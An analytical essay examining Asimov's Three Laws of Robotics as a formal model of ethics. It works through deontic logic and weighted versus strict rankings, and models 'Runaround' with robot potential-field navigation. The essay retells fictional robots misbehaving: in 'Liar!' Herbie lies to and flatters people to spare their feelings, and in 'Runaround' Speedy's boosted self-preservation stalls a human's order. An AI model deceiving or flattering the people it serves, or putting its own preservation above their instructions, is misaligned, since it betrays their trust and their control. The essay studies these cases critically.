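# Asimov's Laws of Robotics as a Formal Model of Ethical Reasoning

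## The Three Laws and what a formal model of ethics requires

The Three Laws of Robotics are a ranked set of rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) imposed on the robots in his fiction. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". Under the Second, it "must obey the orders given it by human beings" unless an order would conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it "must protect its own existence" as long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second. Decades later, Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

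The Three Laws first appeared together in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), a magazine story about two engineers and a robot on Mercury. Readers have often read them as a small ethical theory because they name duties and rank them. It is harder to say whether they are a formal model of ethical reasoning, which is a description of reasoning exact enough to determine which actions are allowed in any described situation.

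Asimov began writing about robots in 1939 and wanted to avoid the stock plot in which a robot turns on its maker. Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, quotes a 1980 essay in which Asimov explained that a robot should be "engineered to meet certain safety standards", like any other machine. The Laws came after the first stories. The magazine versions of "Robbie" and "Reason" did not include them, and "Liar!" (1941) has only the First. Asimov credited the Laws to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and dated them to a conversation on 23 December 1940. Campbell said that Asimov already had them in his head and only needed to state them. By Brown's account, Campbell wrote down a list of the rules that Asimov's robots obeyed. If that is right, the Laws began as a description of how Asimov's robots behaved and only later became rules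 the robots had to follow.

The First Law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Asimov traced this inaction clause to "The Latest Decalogue", Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem about people who think a ban on killing leaves them free to let others die.

### The English text and the mathematics

In the stories, a robot is controlled by its "positronic brain", an imaginary device of platinum and iridium, rather than by the English sentences of the Laws. The engineer Powell in "Runaround" describes the Laws as the rules "built most deeply" into that brain. Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954) explains more. The detective Elijah Baley suspects his partner, the humanlike robot R. Daneel Olivaw, of murder, and asks a roboticist named Gerrigel whether someone could build a robot without the First Law. Gerrigel answers that the Laws are basic assumptions of the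 mathematical theory from which engineers design every positronic brain. He estimates that a theory without them would take fifty years to develop. He adds that no known mathematics can completely analyse a human brain, whereas a robot's brain is "completely analyzable", so engineers know "exactly what the responses to given stimuli must be". This is a very strong claim to have a formal model.

Gerrigel then spends fifteen minutes testing Daneel for the First Law with apparently pointless tasks, including a riddle about the sex of a cousin and an instruction to touch fingertips. Baley complains that none of it has anything to do with harm. Gerrigel compares the test to a doctor tapping a knee. He explains that the First Law affects everything a robot does, so its absence would show in many kinds of ordinary behaviour. If a robot merely looked up the law before acting, a riddle would be unlikely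 to reveal that the law was missing.

There are therefore two things to assess, the text and the imagined mechanism, and they sometimes differ. Gerrigel says that a robot could never kill a man except by pure accident or where killing was necessary "to save the lives of two or more men". Even then, he thinks, the strain would damage its brain beyond repair. The English First Law does not contain this exception or mention numbers. The English wording may be a loose summary of the mathematics, or Gerrigel may be describing how the mathematics works when a robot cannot obey that wording.

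Showing that the wording of the Laws is vague does not show that the mechanism it describes is also vague. But that mechanism is easy to defend because nobody ever had to write down its equations. Asimov described only what his robots do, so readers can check only whether a single rule would produce all of that behavior.

### Ethics, thought experiment or specification

The best-known case for reading the Laws as ethics comes from one of Asimov's characters. In "Evidence", a 1946 story collected in *I, Robot* (1950), the politician Francis Quinn wants to prove that a rival, the lawyer Stephen Byerley, is a robot in human form. He consults Susan Calvin, a "robopsychologist" at the company that makes robots. Calvin tells him that breaking a Law would prove Byerley human, but keeping all of them would not prove him a robot. He "may simply be a very good man", because the Laws are "the essential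 guiding principles of a good many of the world's ethical systems".

She defends this claim law by law. Every human being is supposed to have an instinct of self-preservation, which corresponds to the Third Law. A good person defers to proper authority (a doctor, a boss, the government) even when this makes him somewhat less comfortable or safe, which corresponds to the Second. He also loves others as himself and risks his life to save another, which corresponds to the First.

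The match is looser than Calvin suggests. Her good citizen defers to *proper* authority, while the Second Law requires a robot to obey any human being, even a fool or a criminal. She compares the Third Law, which is a duty for the robot, to a human instinct. She also puts both obedience and rescue above one's own safety, but never mentions a good person disobeying an order to protect someone. She therefore leaves out the First Law's priority over the Second, arguably the part of the scheme with the most moral content. Calvin does establish that the Laws and ordinary morality recommend many of the same actions, but it doesn't follow that a robot and a good man reach those actions by the same reasoning.

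Her colleague Alfred Lanning raises a different objection, that a robot could not do Byerley's job as a prosecutor because the Laws make no allowance for guilt. Calvin replies with the case of a madman who is about to set fire to a house with people in it, and whom a robot can stop only by killing him. She says the robot would do its best not to kill him, but if he died it would need psychotherapy, having broken the First Law in order to keep it "in a higher sense". The text of the Law contains no such higher sense, so Calvin needs an additional rule that tells the robot which half of the First Law to break. She seems to find it in counting heads, since she defends Byerley's work as protecting "the greater number". The case also depends on intent inference (working out what a person wants or plans to do), because the robot has to act before the man has burned anything, on a judgement about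 what he means to do next.

Some later readers side with Calvin, including Googe (2017), who argues in a University of Georgia thesis that Asimov created a "practical, behavior-based ethics for both humans and robots". The information technologist Roger Clarke is more sceptical. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treats the stories as a thought experiment about the consequences of a design, and asks whether rules of this kind could reliably control real machines. He attributes the inconsistencies between stories to the Laws' main role as a literary device, and quotes Asimov's remark that they held "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying plots. Clarke admits that it may seem unfair to analyse the Laws this closely, but he justifies doing so on the grounds that practising roboticists and software developers know them so well that the Laws influence their work, if only subconsciously.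 He concludes that the stories, taken together, count against Asimov's starting idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain a robot.

Asimov chose situations in which the Laws fail because the failures gave him plots, so his stories are poor evidence of how often such rules would fail, though better evidence of how they can fail. One well-described counterexample, even a fictional one, is enough to refute the claim that the Laws settle *every* situation.

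Engineers have disagreed about whether the Laws are a specification at all. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (Singer, 2009) quotes Rodney Brooks, of the robot company iRobot, on why its machines did not follow the Laws: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." The roboticist Daniel Wilson complained that the Laws are in English, which nobody knew how to program. His complaint is somewhat weaker now that developers give language models their rules in English. Brown reports a related objection from a 2004 essay by Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that it is not straightforward to turn a set of statements into "a mind that follows or believes in those statements". This objection has held up better. Other engineers have nevertheless written parts of the Laws into planning programs and mobile robots.

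The idea also recurs outside engineering. On 15 September 2026, the investor Tyler Winklevoss urged AI laboratories to "hardcode" the Laws into their models. Novak (2026) replied in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI* that there are countless ways to define harm and that "Runaround" is about how hard it is to follow rules that look simple. A week later, Kristen French made much the same point about harm in Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026).

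### Four tests

Suppose that someone does take the Laws as a specification. Four questions decide whether it is exact enough to count as a formal model:

1. Do its terms (harm, human, order, conflict) have definitions?
2. Can a robot satisfy all its duties together?
3. Is there an answer for every situation?
4. Can a robot compute that answer from what it knows?

"Harm" is obviously hard to define. Novak gives the example of an AI agent that steals billions of dollars from a bank. The theft physically injures nobody, at least not immediately, but people without money soon lack food and shelter. Asimov himself uses the term inconsistently. Clarke quotes a passage from *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) in which merely repelling a friendly gesture would count as an injury. Yet in *The Caves of Steel*, Daneel points a blaster at an unarmed crowd and threatens to shoot. He suffers no ill effects, because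 the weapon has no charge and the crowd's fright apparently counts for little.

"Human" is no easier to define, and according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, many of the later plots grow out of quibbles over such definitions. To obey an "order", a robot has to tell it from a casual request and then work out what the speaker wanted. Clarke cites a story in which someone tells a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly". The robot, which is far stronger than a man, bends the bar and wrecks the controls of an experiment. "Conflict" attracts less attention than the other terms but may matter most. Before the ranking of the Laws can apply, someone has to decide whether, for example, an order conflicts with the First Law if carrying it out has one chance in a million of hurting a person.

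*Joint satisfaction.* Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes this question precise. It writes "it is obligatory that p" as O(p). A prohibition on p is then O(not p), and p is permissible when O(not p) is false. Clarke describes two people in equal danger and a robot that can protect only one of them. Let a stand for "the robot saves Alice" and b for "the robot saves Ben". The inaction clause yields both O(a) and O(b). Now add two principles that look harmless:

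- Obligations add up: from O(a) and O(b) it follows that O(a and b).
- Nobody has an obligation to do the impossible: if O(p), then p is possible.

The first principle implies that the robot must save both, but the second implies that it has no such obligation, because saving both is impossible. This is a contradiction, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Asimov's robots appear to accept the second principle, since Clarke cites a story in which a robot that knows it cannot prevent a harm has no remaining First Law duty and will not destroy itself trying. If so, either two separate duties do not combine into a duty to fulfil both, or one of the two duties gives way, and the Laws do not indicate which. Philosophers use the term "dilemma" for a situation like this, in which every available action breaks a duty.

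The ranking of the Laws does not settle the conflict between Alice's claim and Ben's, because it deals only with clashes between different Laws and both claims come from the First. The same is true of the two halves of Calvin's madman case. The ranking works through exception clauses. The Second Law, for example, is roughly "if a human orders p, then O(p), unless p would break the First Law". If p would break the First Law, O(p) never arises, so there is no conflict to resolve.

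A formal model of ethics needs to give an answer in every situation, but even consistent rules can leave a robot without one. Clarke asks how a robot should choose between a high probability of a lesser harm to one person and a low probability of a more serious harm to another. The First Law mentions neither probability nor degree of harm, and he finds the stories inconsistent on the point. He also asks whether a robot told to do absolutely nothing until called must still notice a person in danger. If the Laws are suspended while it waits, a burglar could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

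Some of Asimov's robots suffer "freeze-out" (also called "roblock" in the novels), a mental breakdown caused by equal and opposite demands. In a later novel, more advanced robots avoid this by picking one option unpredictably and sticking to it. A formal model could easily accommodate that choice by ruling that both options are permissible, but it could accommodate a robot that stops only if stopping were also permissible.

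Even a complete and consistent set of rules is useless to a robot that cannot work out which case it is in. In "Robbie", a robot nursemaid snatches a girl from the path of a tractor, knocking the breath out of her. In Clarke's reading, the robot judged that a moment's breathlessness was the lesser harm, and it had to do so in an instant. The First Law does not specify how long a robot should consider its options before acting. With more time, the robot might have found a gentler rescue or noticed somebody else in worse danger, but the girl might have died in the meantime.

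The First Law also doesn't limit how far ahead a robot must look. Daneel's blaster has no charge because with a working one he might someday hurt a person by accident. That precaution is sensible, but a kitchen knife might also hurt someone someday, and it is hard to see where such precautions would end. Much of what a robot would have to predict is human behavior, so the problem of inferring people's intentions arises again.

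### Strict ranking and the weighing reading

How well the Laws do on these tests depends on what their ranking means, which has two readings. On the strict reading, a higher Law always overrides a lower one, however little is at stake under the higher. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. On the weighing reading, each Law provides a reason of variable strength for or against an action, and the robot takes the action with the strongest total support.

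A made-up example shows the difference. Someone orders a robot to close a sluice gate before flood water reaches an archive of old documents. Nobody is inside the archive. To reach the gate in time, the robot must shove past a bystander, who would be slightly bruised. The First Law has a weight of 10, the Second a weight of 3 and the Third a weight of 1. The stake under each Law is scored from 0 to 1, and a Law's push is its weight times its stake. A slight bruise scores 0.2 and a broken arm 0.5, while an urgent order scores 1 and a casual one 0.5. The robot is in no danger, so the Third Law contributes nothing.

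| Situation | First Law push (stay) | Second Law push (go) | Strict ranking | Weighing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight bruise, urgent order | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Stay | Go |
| Slight bruise, casual order | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | Stay | Stay |
| Broken arm, urgent order | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Stay | Stay |

Under strict ranking, the robot stays still in both cases, because moving would hurt somebody and staying would not, so the order is never considered. Under the weighing reading, it moves in the first case but stays in the second, where the bystander faces the same bruise, because the person giving the order sounded less insistent. It is strange for an ethical verdict to depend on how insistent an order sounds.

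Giving the First Law a large enough weight makes the two readings coincide only if harms have a minimum size. If no harm ever scores below 0.2, the First Law always outweighs the other two when its weight is above 20, because their scores add up to at most 3 + 1 = 4. But if harms can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough. A harm of 0.001 would require a weight above 4,000, and a smaller harm would require an even larger one.

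Strict ranking could also make robots useless, because almost everything a robot might do carries some slight risk to somebody. If the First Law comes first without exception, the robot must always choose the least risky action, and an order matters only when actions tie for least risky. Clarke observes that, to be useful, a robot must judge how far it may breach the Laws while keeping the risk tolerable. Having the robot ignore risks below some cut-off could repair strict ranking, but the Laws don't specify one, so someone would have to choose it.

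Asimov's writing supports reading the Laws either as a strict ranking or as considerations to be weighed against each other. The English wording of the Laws favours strict ranking, since an order that conflicts with the First Law carries no weight at all. The later novels fit weighing better. Clarke collects passages in which the Third Law is stronger on some planets than on others, and in which harm by action outweighs harm by inaction only "in general". He infers that the Laws are not absolute, and that their force varies with a robot's programming, circumstances, previous instructions and experience.

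"Runaround" combines weighing with strict ranking. Powell explains that conflicts between the rules are "ironed out by the different positronic potentials in the brain". The potentials behind the Second and Third Laws can rise and fall, and the robot Speedy circles a pool of selenium because the two balance. If the Second Law strictly outranked the Third, Speedy would have obeyed his order and walked in. But Powell risks his life on the belief that the First Law's potential will override the other two, however strong they become.

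## "Runaround": an order against self-preservation

Powell and his partner Mike Donovan have been on Mercury for twelve hours, inspecting an abandoned mining station, and the photo-cell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing. The repair needs a kilogram of selenium, which lies in pools on the surface. The men's suits protect them for only twenty minutes in direct sunlight, so Donovan sends the robot, Speedy. He gives the order without urgency. As he later remembers it, he said "Speedy, we need some selenium", told him where to find it, and added "Go get it."

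Five hours after leaving for the pool, seventeen miles away, Speedy has not come back. Donovan has tracked his radio signal and found that he went around the pool in a rough circle four times in two hours. The men ride out on two outdated robots from an earlier expedition. When they get close enough to call to Speedy, he staggers, quotes Gilbert and Sullivan, proposes a game of catch and runs off.

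Powell works out the cause. Volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide is seeping out near the pool, and at Mercury's temperatures carbon monoxide attacks iron, the main material in a robot. Speedy's model is "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer strengthened its Third Law. Donovan's casual tone, meanwhile, made the order weak. Far from the pool, the order is stronger than the Third Law and Speedy goes forward. Closer in, the danger is greater and he retreats. At some distance in between, the two are equal, and he stays there. Powell guesses that the balance has also put half the pathways in Speedy's brain out of order, which would explain the singing.

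Donovan proposes driving Speedy back by increasing the danger. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when it gets hot, so the old robots throw two jars of it onto the ground behind him. Speedy runs from the gas, straight towards the men, but returns to his circle when it drifts away. Powell realises that by pushing on these two Laws they can "only change the position of balance".

With only the First Law left to try, Powell walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back by himself, and calls to Speedy that he himself will die. Speedy takes one step forward, stops and recites more Gilbert and Sullivan. The old robot Powell had been riding must not move without a rider, but it follows him anyway, even after he orders it to stop. Then Speedy, suddenly lucid, seizes Powell and carries him to the shade. Donovan later sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost",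 and he returns in forty-two minutes.

Under a strict ranking of the Laws, Speedy would have kept going at every distance, because stopping short of the pool conflicts with the order. The order does give Speedy a reason to survive, since a robot that falls apart on the way delivers no selenium. But that is a reason to hurry, or to come back and ask for new instructions, not to spend hours in corrosive gas.

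Powell seems to regard the ranking of the laws as a by-product of their strengths. He explains that an order normally sets up a "counterpotential" higher than the potential that danger sets up, so the robot obeys. On this account, the Second Law outranks the Third only when the order's potential is higher, which it wasn't in Speedy's case.

### The balance point

Asimov gives no formula, but a very simple one fits Powell's description. Let r be Speedy's distance in metres from the centre of the pool. Suppose that the order pulls him inwards with a constant strength a, and that the danger pushes him outwards with strength b/r, so that halving the distance doubles the push. The net pull towards the pool is then

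F(r) = a − b/r

which is zero when r = b/a. If a = 2 and b = 20, the balance is at 10 metres. At 20 metres the order pulls with 2 and the danger pushes with 1, so Speedy advances. At 5 metres the danger pushes with 4 and he retreats. Whichever way he strays, the net force brings him back. (Speedy's own circle was large enough to plot on a map, so these numbers are only for convenience.)

The acid acts as a temporary increase in b. With b = 30, the balance point moves out to 15 metres, and it returns to 10 when the gas disperses. A more emphatic order increases a, and with a = 10 Speedy gets to within 2 metres. According to the formula, no order of finite strength could bring him to the centre, because b/r grows without limit as r shrinks. But he only needs to reach the edge of the pool. If that is 1 metre from the centre, the push there is 20, and any stronger order gets the selenium. A robot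 with a more ordinary Third Law, where b is less than 2, would get it on Donovan's casual order. Donovan's last order succeeds, but it differs in both tone and choice of pool, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

If Speedy believed that the men would die without the selenium, the First Law would also pull him towards the pool, with strength c, and the balance would be at b/(a + c). With c = 8, he would circle closer, at 2 metres, but the men would still die. To save them, the combined pull would have to exceed the push from the danger at every distance Speedy must cross, including the last metre, which requires c to be greater than 18. When Powell says that the other two Laws "can't stand against" the First, he is in effect assuming that c is larger than any push the danger can produce.

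Powell's rescue is a much easier test than that because he had come from the cliff and was on the safe side of Speedy. The First Law therefore pulled Speedy away from the gas, in the same direction as the danger pushed him, and only the order, with a strength of 2, pulled the other way. A First Law pull of 1 would have moved the balance point out to b/(a − c), or 20 metres. At a pull of 2 there is no balance point, and Speedy runs all the way to Powell, so a First Law barely stronger than a casual order would have been enough. If Powell had collapsed at the edge of the pool, he would have needed one about nine times as strong.

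The old robot is better evidence than Speedy that the First Law overrides the others, since it broke both a standing rule and a direct order to reach Powell. Speedy's hesitation is harder to interpret. When Powell told him that it was a matter of life and death, he took one step and stopped. Perhaps his scrambled brain had not yet registered the danger, which would be consistent with a strict ranking of the laws. Or perhaps the First Law's pull was weak at first and grew as Powell got worse.

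### Standing still and going round

By itself, the model predicts that Speedy will stand still. Both forces act along the line between him and the pool, so at 10 metres they cancel and leave no net force in any direction. He might overshoot and step back a few times, but then he should stop.

Powell talks as if the balance explained why Speedy circles, but it only partly explains it. The forces balance at every point on the circle, so they neither resist nor cause movement along it. Random staggering would more likely take Speedy back and forth than carry him around four times in two hours, so something has to keep him moving in the same direction. The story mentions only his drunkenness, but he might try a new approach each time the direct one fails, always a little further to the left. A drifting cloud of gas could also keep shifting the point where the forces balance.

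### Robots that steer by forces

Engineers later built robots that work much like this. In *Happy Birthday, Isaac Asimov!*, the roboticist Robin Murphy (2019) writes that she included "Runaround" in her book of robot stories for teaching AI because of this resemblance, not because of the Three Laws. Oussama Khatib introduced the technique, called the artificial potential field, in the 1980s. In the account given by the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the designer treats the robot as a particle that the goal attracts and obstacles repel, and the robot moves in the direction of the total force. The method is fast because the robot needs to calculate the force only at its current position. But the forces can cancel somewhere other than the goal, such as inside a U-shaped obstacle, leaving the robot stuck. Engineers call such a place a local minimum, picturing the robot as rolling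 downhill over a landscape and coming to rest in a hollow.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe their experience with CARMEL, a 125-kilogram wheeled robot at the University of Michigan. The target pulled CARMEL with a constant force, and each obstacle pushed it away with a force that fell with the square of the distance. This is the model above with r² in place of r. Koren and Borenstein entered the obstacles into the robot's map by hand so they could repeat each run exactly.

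They found traps, which they associate with "cyclic behavior", and instability even when CARMEL's path was clear. In a narrow corridor, a small change in width made it swing from side to side until it hit the (imaginary) wall. According to their analysis, this is more likely for a heavy robot at high speed, because its steering lags behind the changing forces. They suspected that other researchers had missed the problem because they used simulations or slow robots. They later abandoned potential fields. Speedy is fast too, and with a similar lag he would probably wobble in and out as he circled.

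His predicament differs from the usual trap in that the thing repelling him is at the goal itself. In the imaginary landscape, the height at distance r from the centre of the selenium pool is a·r − b·ln(r), and the slope gives the force. The height rises without limit towards the centre and is lowest at r = b/a, so the circle of that radius is the lowest ground anywhere.

The nearest real counterpart is a robot whose goal is so close to an obstacle that the obstacle's repulsion keeps the robot from reaching the goal. Ge and Cui (2000), in *New potential functions for mobile robot path planning*, addressed this by making the repulsion also depend on the distance to the goal, so that the goal becomes the lowest point of the potential. This is harmless for a robot parking beside a wall. But with the same change, Speedy would avoid the gas less and less strongly as he approached the place where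 it was thickest, which in effect puts the Second Law back above the Third.

Other remedies suit ordinary traps better than they suit Speedy. A small random "jiggle" can shake a robot out of a shallow hollow, but Speedy would drift back, as he did after the acid. *Escaping Local Minima* (2024) has a robot follow the nearest wall when the total force on it is close to zero. According to *GO-Flock* (2025), many such methods are slow because the robot must get stuck and recognise that it is stuck before it can respond. *The Bulldozer Technique* (2025) instead finds and removes the traps in the field. Designers can also build a field without false minima, but according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* this is usually practical only in simple surroundings.

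Some engineers make their robots circle on purpose. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes methods that add a swirling force around each obstacle, and *FACA* (2025) uses a "roundabout effect" to keep several robots from blocking one another. Circling helps these robots because their goals are on the far side of the obstacle, but it doesn't help Speedy, whose goal is in the middle of the area he circles.

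Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey's deadlock is much easier to break, because a single step to the left makes the left-hand pile nearer and presumably more tempting, whereas a step towards the selenium only makes Speedy retreat. Clarke proposes that a robot recognise the deadlock and then either pick an option arbitrarily or make some arbitrary change, such as moving a short distance, and reconsider. Moving a short distance would free the donkey but not Speedy, while an arbitrary choice would free both, as long as Speedy stuck to it.

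### What the selenium was for

Speedy could go in, go home or keep circling. Going in would carry out the order at some risk to himself, while going home would fail the order but keep him safe. Circling fails the order and also corrodes him, and he is already limping when the men arrive with the acid. Going home is therefore better than circling under the Third Law and no worse under the Second, whatever the weights of the two Laws, as long as the Third has some weight. Speedy circles because he weighs only his next step, which a robot that weighed whole plans would never do. Koren and Borenstein similarly dealt with traps by having a second program plan a new route when the program steering the robot detected one.

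The weights are therefore less to blame, and they would be hard to fix in any case. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (2020) varies only the distance at which two obstacles begin to repel a robot that has to get past them. The robot succeeds at settings of 1 and 0.25, gets stuck at 0.5 and oscillates at 0.1, so making it more or less cautious would not reliably have helped.

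Weighing whole plans would not have saved the men, however. Speedy might reasonably have weighed a casual order against the loss of a robot as expensive as a battleship, and gone home. That would have been the right decision if Donovan had wanted the selenium for something trivial. But without it the photo-cell banks would fail within days and both men would die, which the First Law forbids a robot to allow through inaction. If Speedy had worked out what the selenium was for, the First Law would have applied from the moment Donovan gave the order, and Powell would not have had to walk out into the sunlight.

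Readers tend to supply this inference for him. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell writes that the men tell Speedy they will die if he does not get the selenium. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall the plot, and its version also made the order vital to the crew's survival. In the story, Powell says only that the sun will kill him, and does not mention the selenium. The circle suggests that Speedy did not know that lives depended on it. If he had begun to suspect this, c would have grown over the hours and he would have spiralled inwards, but Donovan's map shows a rough circle.

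It is unclear whether Speedy could have known how serious the order was. Donovan told him "We need some selenium" without saying how urgent the need was. A robot built for Mercury might be expected to know what keeps a station there habitable, but even Donovan thought the errand was "pure routine". The harm was days away and would happen only if Speedy failed, which nobody expected. The order became a matter of life and death largely because Speedy got stuck, and by then he was too confused to notice.

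It might have been enough for Speedy to make a more modest inference, that Donovan wanted selenium and didn't care which pool it came from. The men knew of three pools and had picked this one because it was the nearest. Someone who goes out for bread and finds the bakery on fire will try another bakery, or at least come home and say so. It isn't clear that Speedy knew about the other pools, and his radio was useless at that range. But at sixty miles an hour he was seventeen minutes from the station, so he could have gone back to ask.

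So the missing inference is the larger fault, in the sense that better weights could not have made up for it.

Under the ranking as written, Speedy should go in, which is the right result here. But the same ranking would let any idle order destroy a very expensive robot, so the manufacturer had an obvious motive for strengthening the Third Law. With that law strengthened, Speedy had to tell vital orders from idle ones, and he had only Donovan's tone of voice to go on. Donovan sounded calm because he trusted the robot. Speedy would have had to assign the same value of a to that tone whether the order was a whim or two men's lives depended on it.

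## "Liar!": when every choice harms someone

Speedy could judge what Donovan wanted only from his tone of voice. In "Liar!", Asimov gives a robot almost perfect knowledge of what people want, and it breaks down anyway. RB-34, whom the staff call Herbie, can read minds because of an unexplained fault in his assembly. Only four people at the company know: Susan Calvin, the director Alfred Lanning, the mathematician Peter Bogert and a young officer named Milton Ashe. They keep it secret while they look for the fault.

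Herbie lies to both Calvin and Bogert. Calvin is secretly in love with Ashe, and Herbie offers to tell her what Ashe thinks. She says "Keep quiet", but he tells her anyway that Ashe loves her and that the pretty visitor she has been worrying about is only his cousin. Bogert hopes to become director, so Herbie tells him that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert is next in line. Herbie also falsely says that Bogert is the better mathematician of the two of them.

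Ashe tells Calvin that he is going to marry the visitor. She runs to Herbie, who tries to persuade her that she is dreaming. Then Lanning and Bogert come in, quarrelling, and demand to know whether Lanning has resigned. Herbie shakes his head slightly and will not speak. Calvin asks the two men what kind of harm the First Law forbids, and Bogert answers "any kind". She points out that a robot that reads minds also knows about hurt feelings and dashed hopes, so it tells people whatever they want to hear.

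Calvin then takes her revenge. Herbie knows what went wrong in his assembly, and Lanning and Bogert want the solution, but deep down they do not want to get it from a machine. Calvin tells Herbie over and over that he must not speak, because speaking would hurt them, and that he must speak, because silence would hurt them too. Herbie screams and collapses, and she says he will never speak again.

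Herbie is never wrong about what anybody wants. His mistake in lying to Calvin is about the future. She was bound to hear about the wedding, and he could presumably have read Ashe's plans in Ashe's mind. Like Speedy, he seems to consider only the immediate effects of his next action. Better foresight would have prevented that lie, but it would not have helped him with Calvin's last question, where somebody gets hurt immediately whatever he does.

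### Deriving the contradiction

Let t stand for "Herbie tells the truth", l for "Herbie lies" and s for "Herbie stays silent", and suppose that each would hurt somebody. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The First Law forbids all three, so O(not t), O(not l) and O(not s).
2. Obligations add up, so O(not t and not l).
3. Herbie has to do one of the three, so if he neither tells the truth nor lies, he stays silent. If doing p makes q unavoidable, then O(p) implies O(q). Hence O(s).
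4. By steps 1 and 3, O(s) and O(not s).

Step 4 is not yet a contradiction, because the denial of O(s) is "not O(s)", which is different from O(not s). It becomes one if we add the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so that O(p) excludes O(not p). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, this principle follows from two ideas that are very hard to give up: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an action is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden.

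Calvin's own version is shorter because it doesn't need steps 2 and 3. By the time she gives it, everyone in the room knows that Herbie has the solution, so a lie is useless and he can only tell them or not tell them. Telling hurts, which gives O(not t), but not telling also hurts, which gives O(t).

The inaction clause traps Herbie. If the First Law forbade only injury, he could stay silent and let the two men be disappointed. The weakest premise is probably that he has only these options. Herbie protests that the men want to find the solution "By their own efforts!", which suggests that he could have given them a few hints and let them take the credit.

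A philosopher can escape the contradiction by rejecting one of the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who believe in real dilemmas commonly reject the one in step 3, and others have rejected the one in step 2. Without those principles, Herbie no longer has a duty to stay silent, but he still has three prohibitions and nothing he is allowed to do.

It is also not obvious why a contradiction should make a robot collapse. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a robot that reasoned from these premises could derive a duty to do anything, including something terrible, which would be much more dangerous than stopping. Herbie also survives the question about Lanning's resignation, although either answer would have hurt one of the men and his silence infuriated both. The weighing reading explains this better than strict logic does, because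 silence was the least harmful option then, whereas in the final scene the two sides are about equal. Calvin's pain may also be a simpler cause of the collapse. Just before the end, Herbie begs her to close her mind because it is full of pain and hate. He helped to cause that pain, and neither answer to her question would relieve it.

### Consistent rules and a robot that must act now

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that dilemmas can be real without making a moral code inconsistent. She calls a set of rules consistent if there is "some possible world in which they are all obeyable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Greenspan (1983) illustrates this view with a doctor who has two patients equally in need of him. He ought to save each of them but cannot save both, and his problem is not uncertainty about which one to save.

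Herbie is a good example for Marcus because nobody could blame his predicament on ignorance of what people feel. The First Law also passes her test easily, because a robot might never have to hurt anyone in a world where no robot reads minds and nobody is vain.

But the test is very easy to pass. A rule to answer every question and a rule never to speak are consistent in her sense, because a robot could obey both in a world where nobody asked it anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection with the example of a defence lawyer, who must keep her client's secrets and also be candid with the court. Those duties are compatible in a world where clients never commit perjury, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client just has. Marcus shows that the First Law is not defective simply because Herbie cannot obey it. But a formal model of ethical reasoning also has to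 pick out an action in the robot's actual situation, and "nothing is allowed", though an exact answer, is not one a robot can carry out.

Marcus's view is more useful before a dilemma than during one. She adds a second-order principle, which Greenspan discusses, that people should arrange their lives to avoid such conflicts. Herbie could have followed it with Bogert. If he had refused to discuss Lanning's plans, the two men would never have come to him with opposite hopes about the same fact. The principle would have been harder to follow with Calvin, because she constructed the final dilemma on purpose, and anyone able to do that can disable a robot that breaks down in any dilemma.

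### Comparing harms

*The Robots of Dawn*, which refers back to the events of "Liar!", gives its robots a way to choose when every option does harm. In the passages Clarke quotes, a robot compares the harms, usually giving active harm more weight than passive harm. If the harms are "roughly equal", the robot should choose truth over untruth. If they are exactly equal, an advanced robot avoids freeze-out by choosing unpredictably.

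This replaces a prohibition with a comparison. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* explains why that removes dilemmas. If the required action is the one with the stronger reasons behind it, two competing actions cannot both be required. Absolute prohibitions can reintroduce dilemmas, and "may not injure a human being" reads like one. So the repair changes the First Law from "do no harm" to something like "do the least harm".

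Here is how it might work on Herbie's first lie, with invented numbers. Calvin feels part of the hurt at once and the rest only if she later discovers that Ashe loves someone else.

| What Herbie does | Hurt now | Further hurt if she finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 6 | 0 |
| Stays silent | 2 | 5 |
| Lies | 0 | 9 |

Let p be the probability that Calvin finds out. The expected hurt is 6 for the truth, 2 + 5p for silence and 9p for the lie. The lie is best if p is below 0.5, silence is best between 0.5 and 0.8, and the truth is best above 0.8. Herbie behaved as if p were zero, but Ashe was about to marry, so p was close to 1 and a robot following the repaired rule would have told her the truth.

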